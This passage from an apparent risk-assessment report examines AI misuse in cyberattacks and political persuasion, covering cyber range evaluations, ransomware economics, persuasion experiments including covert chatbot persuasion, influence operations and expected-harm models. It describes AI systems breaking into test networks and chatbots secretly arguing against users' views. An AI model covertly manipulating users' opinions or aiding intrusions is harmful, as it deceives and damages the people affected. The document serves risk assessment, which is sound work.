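It is less clear that the total number of attacks has risen. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that earlier in November, experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. The later figures may differ only because they are more recent, but both observations could also be true if AI is replacing human work in attacks that would have happened anyway. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks a month and the share using AI rises from 5% to 30%. AI-assisted attacks would increase sixfold while the number of victims stayed the same. Counts of AI-assisted attacks can also mislead because current tools are noisy, so defenders may notice them more often than careful human intruders.

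### Speed and volume, or new abilities

British officials have mostly described AI as making familiar attacks faster and more numerous. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not to change their goals fundamentally. The agency wrote in November that the new hacking programs exploited no new kinds of weakness and gave typical attackers nothing they could not already get. According to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), AI companies' models that reached real systems during security evaluations last summer mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

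The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) a week after that November post, on the same day as AISI's Zero Energy results. Those results are hard to describe as a gain in speed, because GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, and the two Astra models found unplanted routes through a better defended network. Astra's ability to find and use unreported flaws in Chrome, part of the evidence for its Critical designation, is also hard to describe that way.

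The two positions are mostly compatible, because the November post describes what attackers were doing, largely with cheap models, while the ranges test the best closed models with safeguards off. "Speed and volume" seems a fair summary of the attacks seen so far, but no longer of what AI can do. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, they would match September's GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. That is only an extrapolation, and AISI cautions that the gap it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

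Whether a capability is new also depends on what it is compared with. Solving Zero Energy is new for AI, but a skilled human team might have managed it too. The models could still mainly reduce labour costs for a state with such a team, but they would let most criminals buy scarce expertise. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that multiplying expertise can have different effects from multiplying basic competence, because expertise is rare and gives its holders an advantage. A thousand more people guessing weak passwords would mostly threaten careless organisations, while a thousand more experts would threaten careful ones too.

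### Costs that remain after the break-in

A criminal earns nothing from a flaw until someone uses it against a victim who can pay. When attempts are cheap, criminals can afford to target niche systems too, as *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) also argues. But someone still has to work out which of the many openings lead to anything valuable. AISI's engineers found this laborious even on a system they had built.

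Ransomware groups often leave the break-in to specialists. The median time between a specialist's break-in and the handover to another group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Specialists now often install the second group's software during the break-in. AI can hardly shorten a 22-second handover, so a group that gets its access this way would save at most what it pays the specialist if it had an AI break in instead.

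AI agents may also benefit from earlier break-ins. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using another model's progress on the same target. In 2025, 30% of ransomware attacks started from access that somebody else had already gained, twice the share in 2024. A test that always starts with an untouched system could therefore overstate what an attack costs.

Collecting a ransom is a separate expense from breaking in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal pays $900 for a break-in and $3,000 to negotiate the ransom and launder it. An AI that does the break-in for $142 cuts that cost by 84% but the total by 19%. Cyber ranges and bug bounties measure only the cost of the break-in. An assessor would need evidence from criminal cases or the laundering market to know whether AI also lowers the cost of negotiation and laundering.

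Even when attempts are cheap, attackers still risk arrest, and the risk grows with the number of victims. During AISI's test on its own platform, a basic alerting system detected nothing, but a more advanced one flagged some of the agents' behaviour as suspicious. Suppose each victim gives investigators an independent 1% chance of identifying the attacker. A hacker who breaks into 14 companies then has a 13% chance of being identified, and one whose agents break into 300 has a 95% chance. A hacker whose government tolerates attacks on foreigners may not care, but one within reach of the police would have to stop long before the model fees became a problem.

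## How persuasion assessments count cost

Propagandists rarely find out whether they changed anyone's mind, whereas hackers can usually tell whether a break-in worked. Most evidence on AI persuasion therefore comes from experiments that ask people for their opinions before and after they read a message or have a conversation. People debating the danger often treat three questions as one: whether AI persuades better than people do, whether it makes propaganda cheaper to produce, and whether it helps propaganda reach more people.

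The distinction matters because the three improvements can have very different effects. Suppose a campaign has $100,000 (all numbers here are invented). It spends $1 to reach each person, 10 cents on writing and 90 cents on getting the person's attention, and one person in 100 changes their mind. The campaign persuades 1,000 people. If AI made the writing free, it would persuade about 1,100. If AI made the messages twice as persuasive, it would persuade 2,000. If AI cut the cost of attention by 90%, it would persuade about 5,300.

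### Whether AI persuades better

AI-written messages have been about as persuasive as human-written ones for some years. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested 720 messages by 24 models on nearly 26,000 people. The best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and the researchers expected little further gain from making models larger.

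Results for conversations have been different. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and several kinds of people argue for positions on ten British policy issues in text chats. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved these ratings, compared with an AI chat about a non-political topic, and how much further AI moved them.

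| Comparison | Effect of the comparison, in points | What AI adds, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | 0 | About 13 |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses. In the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their earlier conversations. The coaching increased the number of facts they used by about half, but the improvement in their persuasiveness could have been due to chance.

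Most of AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

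The experiment may overstate what AI adds to a well-prepared campaign. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A real campaign could give its staff prepared answers to paste, which might close part of the gap without any AI.

In another experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a British firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI's effect was just over three times the canvassers', but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7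 pence is more reliable, with a plausible range of 11 to 18 pence.

A fundraising firm might save more on wages by using AI than it gained in donations. The experiment paid canvassers £140 an hour, or about £23 for a typical ten-minute conversation. Even at £15 an hour, the same conversation would cost £2.50 in wages, while the model fees would probably be well under £1. Because donations were limited to £1, the experiment can't show whether AI would also do better at obtaining large or regular gifts.

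These results are most relevant to a campaign whose audience is already willing to talk. The policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers paid people to take part. A political campaign that texts strangers would have to get them to reply before AI's advantage in conversation could matter.

### Covert persuasion in everyday use

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion while people used a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other common features, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, each member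 of one of those groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from the open conversation. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts in support of one percentage point from the covert arguments and 21 from the open conversation. The covert effect on that question could plausibly be anywhere from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

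Part of the reason is that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned. This was despite the researchers paying people to have ten conversations a week and adding features that encouraged talk about the economy. But after Velez and colleagues adjusted for users who never saw an argument, the effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

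Timing probably also made the difference look larger, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. The covert effect was 0.099 among users whose conversations had offered a chance to raise the subject in the day before the final survey. That group was not randomly chosen, so this figure is only suggestive.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that chatbots pose to democracies. They seem right about how persuasive chatbots are in ordinary use. But a company that controls a popular chatbot already has a large audience, so a weak effect can gain it more supporters than a strong effect on a small audience would. If the one-point estimate held for a million users, covert persuasion would gain about 10,000 supporters. Open conversations would have to reach about 48,000 people, or 4.8% of the users, to gain as many.

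Getting 4.8% of people to have a political conversation with a chatbot may be difficult. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, advertised such a conversation on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, an open attempt to persuade a million people would gain fewer than 2,000 supporters.

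Only someone who controls the chatbot's instructions, such as the company that runs it, can use the covert method. For such a company, the model fees would matter less than the risk of losing customers. Users who received covert arguments rated the chatbot as more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, although they used it about as much during the study. Outside auditors could also detect the arguments by sending the same questions repeatedly and looking for a change in the answers. Arguing more forcefully would make detection more likely.

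### Written text and other AI models as baselines

How much AI adds over a written message depends on whether the AI also writes a message or holds a conversation. If it writes a message, it may add almost nothing. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that Claude 3 Opus wrote arguments on new policy issues that were about as persuasive as human ones. A conversation might add several points, but none of the experiments described here tests a conversation with a 2026 model against a good leaflet.

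Chen and colleagues compared AI conversations with videos. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points. In the second, a chatbot did no better than real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbots used Claude models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models might do better.

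Even when the baseline is no message, the result depends on the AI's instructions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that people who discussed a topic with a model were 3.5 percentage points more likely to agree with the model's position than people who had no conversation. The paper attributes the large effects to models that researchers told to argue for a side. Models that simply discussed the topic had no clear effect.

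An attacker might use another AI instead of Claude. In a separate test by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation moved opinion by 0.82 standard deviations with Claude Sonnet 5 and by 0.56 with the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, Claude adds 0.82 standard deviations for a propagandist who would otherwise say nothing, but only 0.26 for one who already has DeepSeek.

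The baseline should therefore be what the campaign would do without the AI. A small group that can't afford staff might otherwise contact nobody, so its use of AI should be compared with no persuasion. An organisation that replaces its canvassers with AI would gain 5.9 points, judging by the policy experiment, and would also save their wages. The comparison with debaters shows how good AI has become, but hardly any campaign could have world champions talk to voters one at a time.

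### The cost of writing propaganda

In 2023, the main concern was that AI would make propaganda cheaper to write. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) modelled a propagandist who could pay people either to write social media posts or to check AI drafts. Reports about Russian operations suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. A human-written post cost about 44 cents on average, while the fee for an AI draft was between 0.06 and 2.4 cents.

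Let *w* be the hourly wage, *L* the number of posts a person writes in an hour, *α* how many times faster the person can check a draft than write a post, *c* the model fee per draft, and *p* the share of drafts that are usable. AI saves money if

(*w*/(*αL*) + *c*) / *p* < *w*/*L*.

The fee is so small compared with wages that this is roughly the same as *α* > 1/*p*. Suppose someone can write 15 posts or check 60 drafts in an hour. If a quarter of the drafts are usable, checking also produces 15 posts an hour, so the AI saves no labour. If three quarters are usable, checking produces 45 posts an hour, and the labour cost per post falls by two thirds.

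Musser did not know how much faster it was to check a draft than to write one, so he tried values from two to ten times. On average, AI started to save money when about 25% of its drafts were usable, with a plausible range of 12% to 51%. Models had probably reached that level already. In an earlier test he cites, only two of the 18 propaganda articles GPT-3 wrote were off topic. If 75% of drafts were usable, a propagandist would save about $3 million on ten million posts, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

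In Musser's model, the effect of a company monitoring its users also depends on the baseline. If propagandists could otherwise only write by hand, a company that caught and banned them often enough could eliminate everything they saved by using its language model. But if they could switch to an open-weight model that worked 90% as well, Musser estimated that monitoring would cost them less than $250,000 over ten million posts.

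He left out the cost of running fake accounts and distributing the posts, which he notes can be higher than the cost of writing. Ten million posts at 44 cents each cost $4.4 million to write, and a saving of $3 million would cut that by about two thirds. If accounts and distribution cost a hypothetical $10 million more, the same saving would cut the total by 21%.

His model also leaves out quality. AI could write posts without the repeated text and foreign-sounding phrases that have exposed some past campaigns. Platforms might then take longer to remove the accounts, which would also lower the cost of distribution. An assessor who counted only the cost of writing would miss this saving.

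### The cost per person persuaded

Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of gaining one supporter, the persuasion equivalent of cost per success. In their first experiment, support rose by 13 percentage points, and about five of those points remained after five weeks. They therefore assumed that 20 conversations would gain one lasting supporter, and tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot.

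Ordinary advertisements cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. With about five cents per conversation in model fees, the total was $3.68 per conversation, or $74 per supporter. Counting only the model fees would have given $1 per supporter. The other methods were advertising a $1 payment and recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of YouTube video advertisements at $50 per thousand views. They also asked 12 experts how much of the experimental effect would remain outside an experiment. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used 1%, a deliberately cautious choice, because real campaigns usually change opinion little. The table also shows the result for the median answer and the chatbot's cost excluding attention.

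| What the estimate counts | Cost per supporter |
|---|---|
| Chatbot: model fees only | $1 |
| Chatbot: fees and advertising | $74 |
| Chatbot: fees, advertising and a $1 payment | $53 |
| Chatbot: fees and recruitment through Prolific | $48 |
| Video: views, if 1% of the effect remains | $100 |
| Video: views, if 14% of the effect remains | $7 |

Attention accounts for nearly 99% of the $74 cost. Making the model free would lower the cost to about $73, while doubling its persuasiveness would lower it to $37. Better persuasion can therefore save a campaign much more money than cheaper text, because the campaign gains more supporters from each conversation it pays for.

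The estimate does not establish that chatbots are cheaper than video. It applies the harshest expert discount to the videos and none to the chatbot, even though people who answer an advertisement may be harder to persuade than people in a paid study. At these prices, video costs less than the chatbot's $74 per supporter if it keeps more than about 1.4% of its experimental effect, which all but the most pessimistic experts would probably expect. A fairer comparison would also discount the chatbot, which would cost about $147 per supporter if half its effect remained.

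Chatbot campaigns may also run out of people willing to talk. Chen and colleagues estimated that recruiting all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 American users would gain only 5,500 supporters, however much money a campaign had. Showing the $1 advertisement to 130 million adults would gain about 57,000 supporters. A month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 supporters if 1% of the effect remained, or 294,000 if 14% did.

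In a small election, a group may have enough money to persuade the voters it needs but not find enough who are willing to talk. *Tailored Truths* (2025) suggests that cheaper AI persuasion would bring contests such as local council elections within reach of groups with small budgets. At $53 each, 50 supporters would cost only $2,650. But if all 5,000 voters in a town saw the $1 advertisement and responded like the people in the test, 44 would have a conversation and about two would become supporters. A neighbour with an active local group chat would have a much better chance of gaining 50.

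### Whether attention limits propaganda

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argued that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown. False stories were already plentiful, free to access and cheap to make, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. Most of the audience was a small group of active users who sought them out, often because they distrusted institutions or were strong partisans. More supply would therefore change little, because AI would not increase the demand for false stories or the time people have to read them.

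They made a similar argument about quality, since a more convincing false story has no effect on people who never see it. They cited an estimate that AI would have to improve the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable news to tip the balance toward misinformation. Simon and Altay later applied the argument to elections in *Generative AI and elections*. In the terms used for other attacks, they think the binding constraint is attention rather than writing.

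Later experiments support much of this. In both the advertising test and the covert chatbot experiment, it was hard to get people to encounter an argument at all. Hackenburg and colleagues note that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is.

The argument is weaker where AI changes how a campaign reaches people. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the possibility of chatbots that form relationships with people before feeding them misinformation, because it was then entirely speculative. By 2026, campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI to hold text conversations with voters. Simon, Altay and Mercier also relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies, and acknowledged that AI might do more damage elsewhere.

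Chatbots could also spread other people's propaganda. CyberScoop's *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (2026) describes a network of fake local news sites in 14 American states that was apparently meant to influence chatbots' answers about candidates. If this works, a propagandist could reach a chatbot's users without paying for advertisements or controlling the chatbot. Its reach would still be limited by how often users ask about politics. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to figures cited by Velez and colleagues.

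OpenAI's reports on covert campaigns show how propagandists find an audience. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) observes that propagandists typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign. OpenAI rated their severity at 4 and 5 out of 6, the first campaigns it had reported as high-impact, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

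The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators recruited locals who apparently did not know who they were working for. These employees, rather than AI, seem to have produced much of the centre's published research. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) describes how the operators also used ChatGPT for office work, including updates for their bosses.

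The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and used them to place articles in real publications. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) puts the number of articles at nearly 100. The operators also used AI to write many social media comments, but Antoniuk reports that these appeared to attract little attention.

The contrast within the Iranian campaign supports one part of the 2023 argument and weakens another. Being cheap to produce was not enough to win the mass-produced comments an audience. But an editor who accepts an article gives the propagandist access to the publication's readers, and AI can help someone write articles good enough to be accepted. Better writing then brings attention, so an assessment that treats the cost of writing and the cost of attention as separate would underestimate what AI adds.

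These cases do not measure how much AI contributed. The operators might have placed some of the articles without it, and a severity rating describes the whole campaign, including the work of unwitting employees. OpenAI can also report only campaigns that used its products and that it noticed. In 2026, OpenAI described another Russian operation, built around a website with copied academic work, that was elaborate but seems to have reached relatively few people. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign propaganda but considers it unsettled whether such campaigns influence public opinion.

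### How long the effects last

Most of a conversation's effect disappears within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the policy experiments for their opinions again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. AI's advantage over people therefore shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

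The cost per supporter therefore depends on when the campaign needs the support. At $3.68 per conversation, the immediate 13-point effect in Chen and colleagues' first experiment would cost $28 per supporter, compared with $74 after five weeks. If the effect then shrank to about 14% of its original size, as it did for AI in the policy experiments, each supporter who remained after ten months would cost about $200. This is a rough calculation because the two studies measured opinion differently and used different models.

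A campaign can avoid much of the decay by waiting until just before a vote, but that leaves human persuaders limited time. Ten million conversations of 14 minutes each would take about 2.3 million hours, or a 40-hour week for about 58,000 canvassers. An AI system could hold them within days if enough people agreed to talk. An average cost per conversation could therefore understate how much AI's speed matters in the last week of a campaign.

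Repetition might also make the effects last, but there is little evidence either way. In the covert experiment, the effect did not clearly grow across the weekly surveys. Users likely to encounter many arguments received more than twice as many as those likely to encounter few, but were no more persuaded. Repeated long conversations could work differently from repeated brief mentions, and Hackenburg and colleagues recommend testing this.

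### Small shifts and catastrophes

A small average shift in opinion is difficult to weigh against a disaster such as an engineered pandemic. In a two-way vote, a side that gains one percentage point narrows the gap by two, so the gain changes the result only if that side would otherwise have lost by less than two points. Velez and colleagues point out that even their small covert effect could matter in a close election. In most elections, the same shift would not change the winner, though it could still affect how politicians judge public opinion.

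Even when persuasion changes an election result, people disagree about the harm. Supporters of the winning side may think the country benefited, while almost nobody would say that about a pandemic. An assessor could instead count the manipulation itself as the harm, whoever wins, but would then have to compare millions of slightly manipulated voters with deaths. OpenAI avoided that comparison when it removed persuasion from its main safety framework.

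Rival campaigns may also cancel each other out. If both sides use equally persuasive AI and reach the same number of people, the net change in votes could be close to zero, even though each campaign had an effect. An experiment that tests one side at a time would not show this. The danger would be greater when one side has much better access to AI or to an audience, which is one reason Hackenburg and colleagues worry about the companies that control the best models.

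Averages can also hide rare but serious effects. An average rise of one point on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved by one point, or that one person in 100 moved by the full 100. If an AI convinced one user in 100,000 to commit violence, an experiment with 3,000 participants would have about a 3% chance of including one such person. The average opinion would hardly change, and the researchers would probably report a small effect.

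## Turning a change in cost into expected harm

A model that saves phishers 34 minutes per email is hard to compare with one that raises novices' success in a laboratory by two percentage points. An assessor can compare them by estimating how much extra harm each would cause. For any type of attack, the expected harm in a year is the number of attempts (*N*), times the probability that an attempt succeeds (*p*), times the harm per success (*h*). The harm that AI adds is this product with AI minus the same product without it, summed over all types of attack:

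Σ (*N*₁*p*₁*h*₁ − *N*₀*p*₀*h*₀),

where 1 means "with AI" and 0 means "without AI". The table shows where each cost mainly enters.

| Measure | Term it mainly changes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Attempts | The same budget pays for more attacks |
| Time | Attempts | A team that works faster finishes more attacks in a year |
| Skill | Attempts and success | More people can try, and they make fewer mistakes |
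| Quality | Success or harm per success | A better email fools more people, and a better weapon injures more |
| Access | Any term | An attacker who cannot get the materials never succeeds |
| Risk of being caught | Attempts | Fear of arrest stops some people from trying |

If attackers use the time they save to prepare better, they raise *p* instead of *N*. The assessor should not count the same hours in both terms.

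### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals without AI make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% of them succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If AI makes the attacks cheaper but sloppier, so that criminals make 1,400 attempts and 4% succeed, the expected harm rises by 12% to $56 million, even though the average attempt is less likely to work.

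The 4% success rate is an average that could arise in different ways. Perhaps every criminal switched to AI and their attacks now fail more often. Or perhaps established criminals still make 1,000 attempts and succeed in 5% of them, while newcomers with AI make 400 more and succeed in 1.5%. Both give 56 successes. If newcomers cause the increase, keeping them away from the model would remove it. Otherwise, the developer would also have to stop established criminals, who are probably better at getting around identity checks.

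### How attempts respond to cost

The result depends heavily on how many more attempts people make when attacks become cheaper, which neither trials with volunteers nor cyber ranges show. Suppose AI halves the cost of an attempt in the example and lowers the success rate from 5% to 4%.

| What limits the number of attempts | Attempts with AI | Expected harm | Change from $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
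| Something AI does not affect, such as fear of arrest | 1,000 | $40 million | −$10 million |
| A fixed budget | 2,000 | $80 million | +$30 million |
| Price, with many people waiting for it to fall | 4,000 | $160 million | +$110 million |

The break-even point is 1,250 attempts. An evaluator could measure the cost and the success rate perfectly and still not know whether AI had reduced harm or tripled it. Past price drops, such as when criminals began selling ready-made phishing kits, might provide some evidence, but other things changed at the same time.

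### The SaferAI cyber models

Researchers led by the organisation SaferAI published nine models of this kind in December 2025, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The models split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes per year. AI could increase both, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by giving more people a reason to attack and by letting each attacker work faster.

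Each model covers one combination of attacker, target and method. The scenarios range from amateurs who send phishing emails to state agencies that spy on governments, with data theft, ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure in between. The researchers chose attacks that were common and realistic, and that they expected AI to help with. Because of this last criterion, the nine results cannot show how much AI raises cybercrime in general.

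The table gives the researchers' baseline for ransomware attacks by groups of about ten people on small companies. The baseline is based mostly on reports written before criminals widely used AI.

| Factor | Best estimate | Plausible range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 1 to 40 | A chain of guesses that starts from about 700 users of rented ransomware |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Staff time suggests 150, and past successes suggest 350 |
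| Chance of technical success | 6.4% | Separate range for each stage | Product of the estimates for each stage |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 in ransom, plus $300,000 to $1.5 million in recovery | Industry surveys |

Multiplying the best estimates gives about $100 million a year. The number of groups is especially uncertain. The researchers assumed that about 200 of the 700 were groups of the right size, that 40% of these attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those still left got in by exploiting a software flaw. Each share is plausible, but an error in any of them changes the total proportionally.

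Money hardly limits attempts in this scenario, because hardware and software cost the group a few thousand dollars a month and the ransomware's suppliers take about a fifth of each ransom instead of charging in advance. Staff time limits attempts much more. The researchers estimated that an average attempt takes one person about five days, so six people could make about six attempts a week, which they halved to three to allow for delays and coordination. On those assumptions, making the software free would leave the group's capacity at about 150 attempts a year, while an AI that halved the work per attempt would double it to 300.

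To estimate what AI changes, the researchers used benchmark scores from Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, the set of real flaws with bounties. They asked experts what value each factor would have if a given task were the hardest one an AI could solve. Some of the links between benchmarks and factors are weak. For instance, neither benchmark tests negotiation, so the researchers linked the size of the ransom to Cybench, partly because scores on its cryptography puzzles are some evidence of how well criminals could encrypt a victim's files.

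Nine human experts answered these questions for one scenario, the ransomware attack on small companies. They gave estimates separately, discussed them and then revised them. Each expert had to make up to 50 estimates, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. On the ransomware scenario, Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also predicted a much larger increase in total risk. The results for eight of the nine scenarios therefore depend on a method that may considerably understate how much AI increases risk.

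The researchers combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each uncertain quantity to those that depend on it. Here, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the factors and from the factors to the total harm. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's estimates and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to produce a range of totals. Each total uses only one expert's estimates, so a pessimist's estimates aren't mixed with an optimist's.

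With the best AI of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought unreliable AI tools might hinder skilled teams. That is possible, but part of the fall is an artefact, because the simulated experts often narrowed the baseline ranges. For example, if the baseline range for a factor is 1 to 40, with a best guess of 10, the average is well above 10. Narrowing the range to 8 to 12 lowers the average without changing the best guess.

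No single factor drove the increase across all the scenarios. The researchers used logarithms to divide the change among the factors, so that the contributions add up even though the factors multiply. In the earlier example, where attempts rise by 40% and the success rate falls by 20%, this method attributes 60% of the total movement to attempts and −40% to the success rate.

The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts expected that more attempts would attract the police and strain the attackers' infrastructure. The human experts also doubted that groups would want to make many more attempts, though they found this hard to take into account. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' most likely number of attempts per group rose only from 200 to about 215 with the AI of late 2025, and to about 250 with an AI that could solve every benchmark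 task. Their estimate of the number of groups rose from 10 to about 12 and then 18. These figures describe how attackers respond to lower costs, but they are judgments that nobody has checked against what attackers do.

Better data on attempts would not remove most of the uncertainty. The researchers calculated that the four factors contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty in the total, even though the human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The numbers are also dated, since the best models solved roughly half of Cybench at the time and about 93% by mid-2026, according to Anterola and colleagues.

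### Estimates from a $500 billion baseline

The SaferAI models start from individual kinds of attack, whereas Anterola and colleagues start from the damage that all cybercrime does in a year and ask how much AI adds to it. Their total comes from GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, which reviewed 27 earlier estimates ranging from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. GovAI's own estimate is about $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It includes $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses, and $100 billion in spending on defence, but omits stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, but many victims never report a crime, and most reports to the FBI come from Americans.

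Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack and estimate how much public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add to each. The table shows five of the ten.

| Type of attack | Attempts per year without AI | Success without AI | Damage per success | Extra attempts with AI | Success of the extra attempts | Harm added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
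| Business email fraud | 2 million | 17% | $250,000 | 15% | 20% | $15 billion |
| Ransomware, large companies | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | 10% | 60% | $12 billion |
| Unknown flaws in well-defended organisations | 2,500 | 20% | $50 million | 5% | 1% | $0.06 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | $3 billion | 2% | 0.2% | $0.01 billion |

All ten together add $67.9 billion a year. Nearly every number behind this total is an assumption, as the paper acknowledges. The paper chose its figures for attempts, success and damage so that the harm without AI totals $500 billion, and it has no measurements to support the extra attempts. The data allow very different choices. For example, the paper assumes that 20% of ransomware attempts against small companies succeed without AI, whereas the SaferAI researchers estimated 6.4% for one type of such attack.

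The 60%, the main figure that comes from a test, is the share of attempts in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated corporate network with no active defenders. If the model had never completed the network, the total would still be about $49.9 billion, because most of it comes from phishing, fraud and other attacks that need little skill. The estimate therefore depends more on how many extra attempts criminals make than on the capability that evaluators tested.

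It also assumes that AI does not help existing attackers succeed more often. In six types of attack, the success rate assumed for the extra attempts is higher than the baseline. If AI raised existing attackers' success to those higher rates, it would add another $96.5 billion, bringing the total to about $164 billion.

Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure figure that depends on how the developer releases the model. The figure is 1 for public access and 2 for open weights, because anyone can copy and modify them. If only vetted customers get access, the figure is lowest for amateurs, who would rarely pass identity checks, and highest for state hackers, who could pose as a legitimate business. These figures are also assumptions. The next table shows the added harm under three estimates of the damage without AI.

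| Release | Multiplier | $100 billion baseline | $500 billion baseline | $1 trillion baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
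| The developer's staff only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

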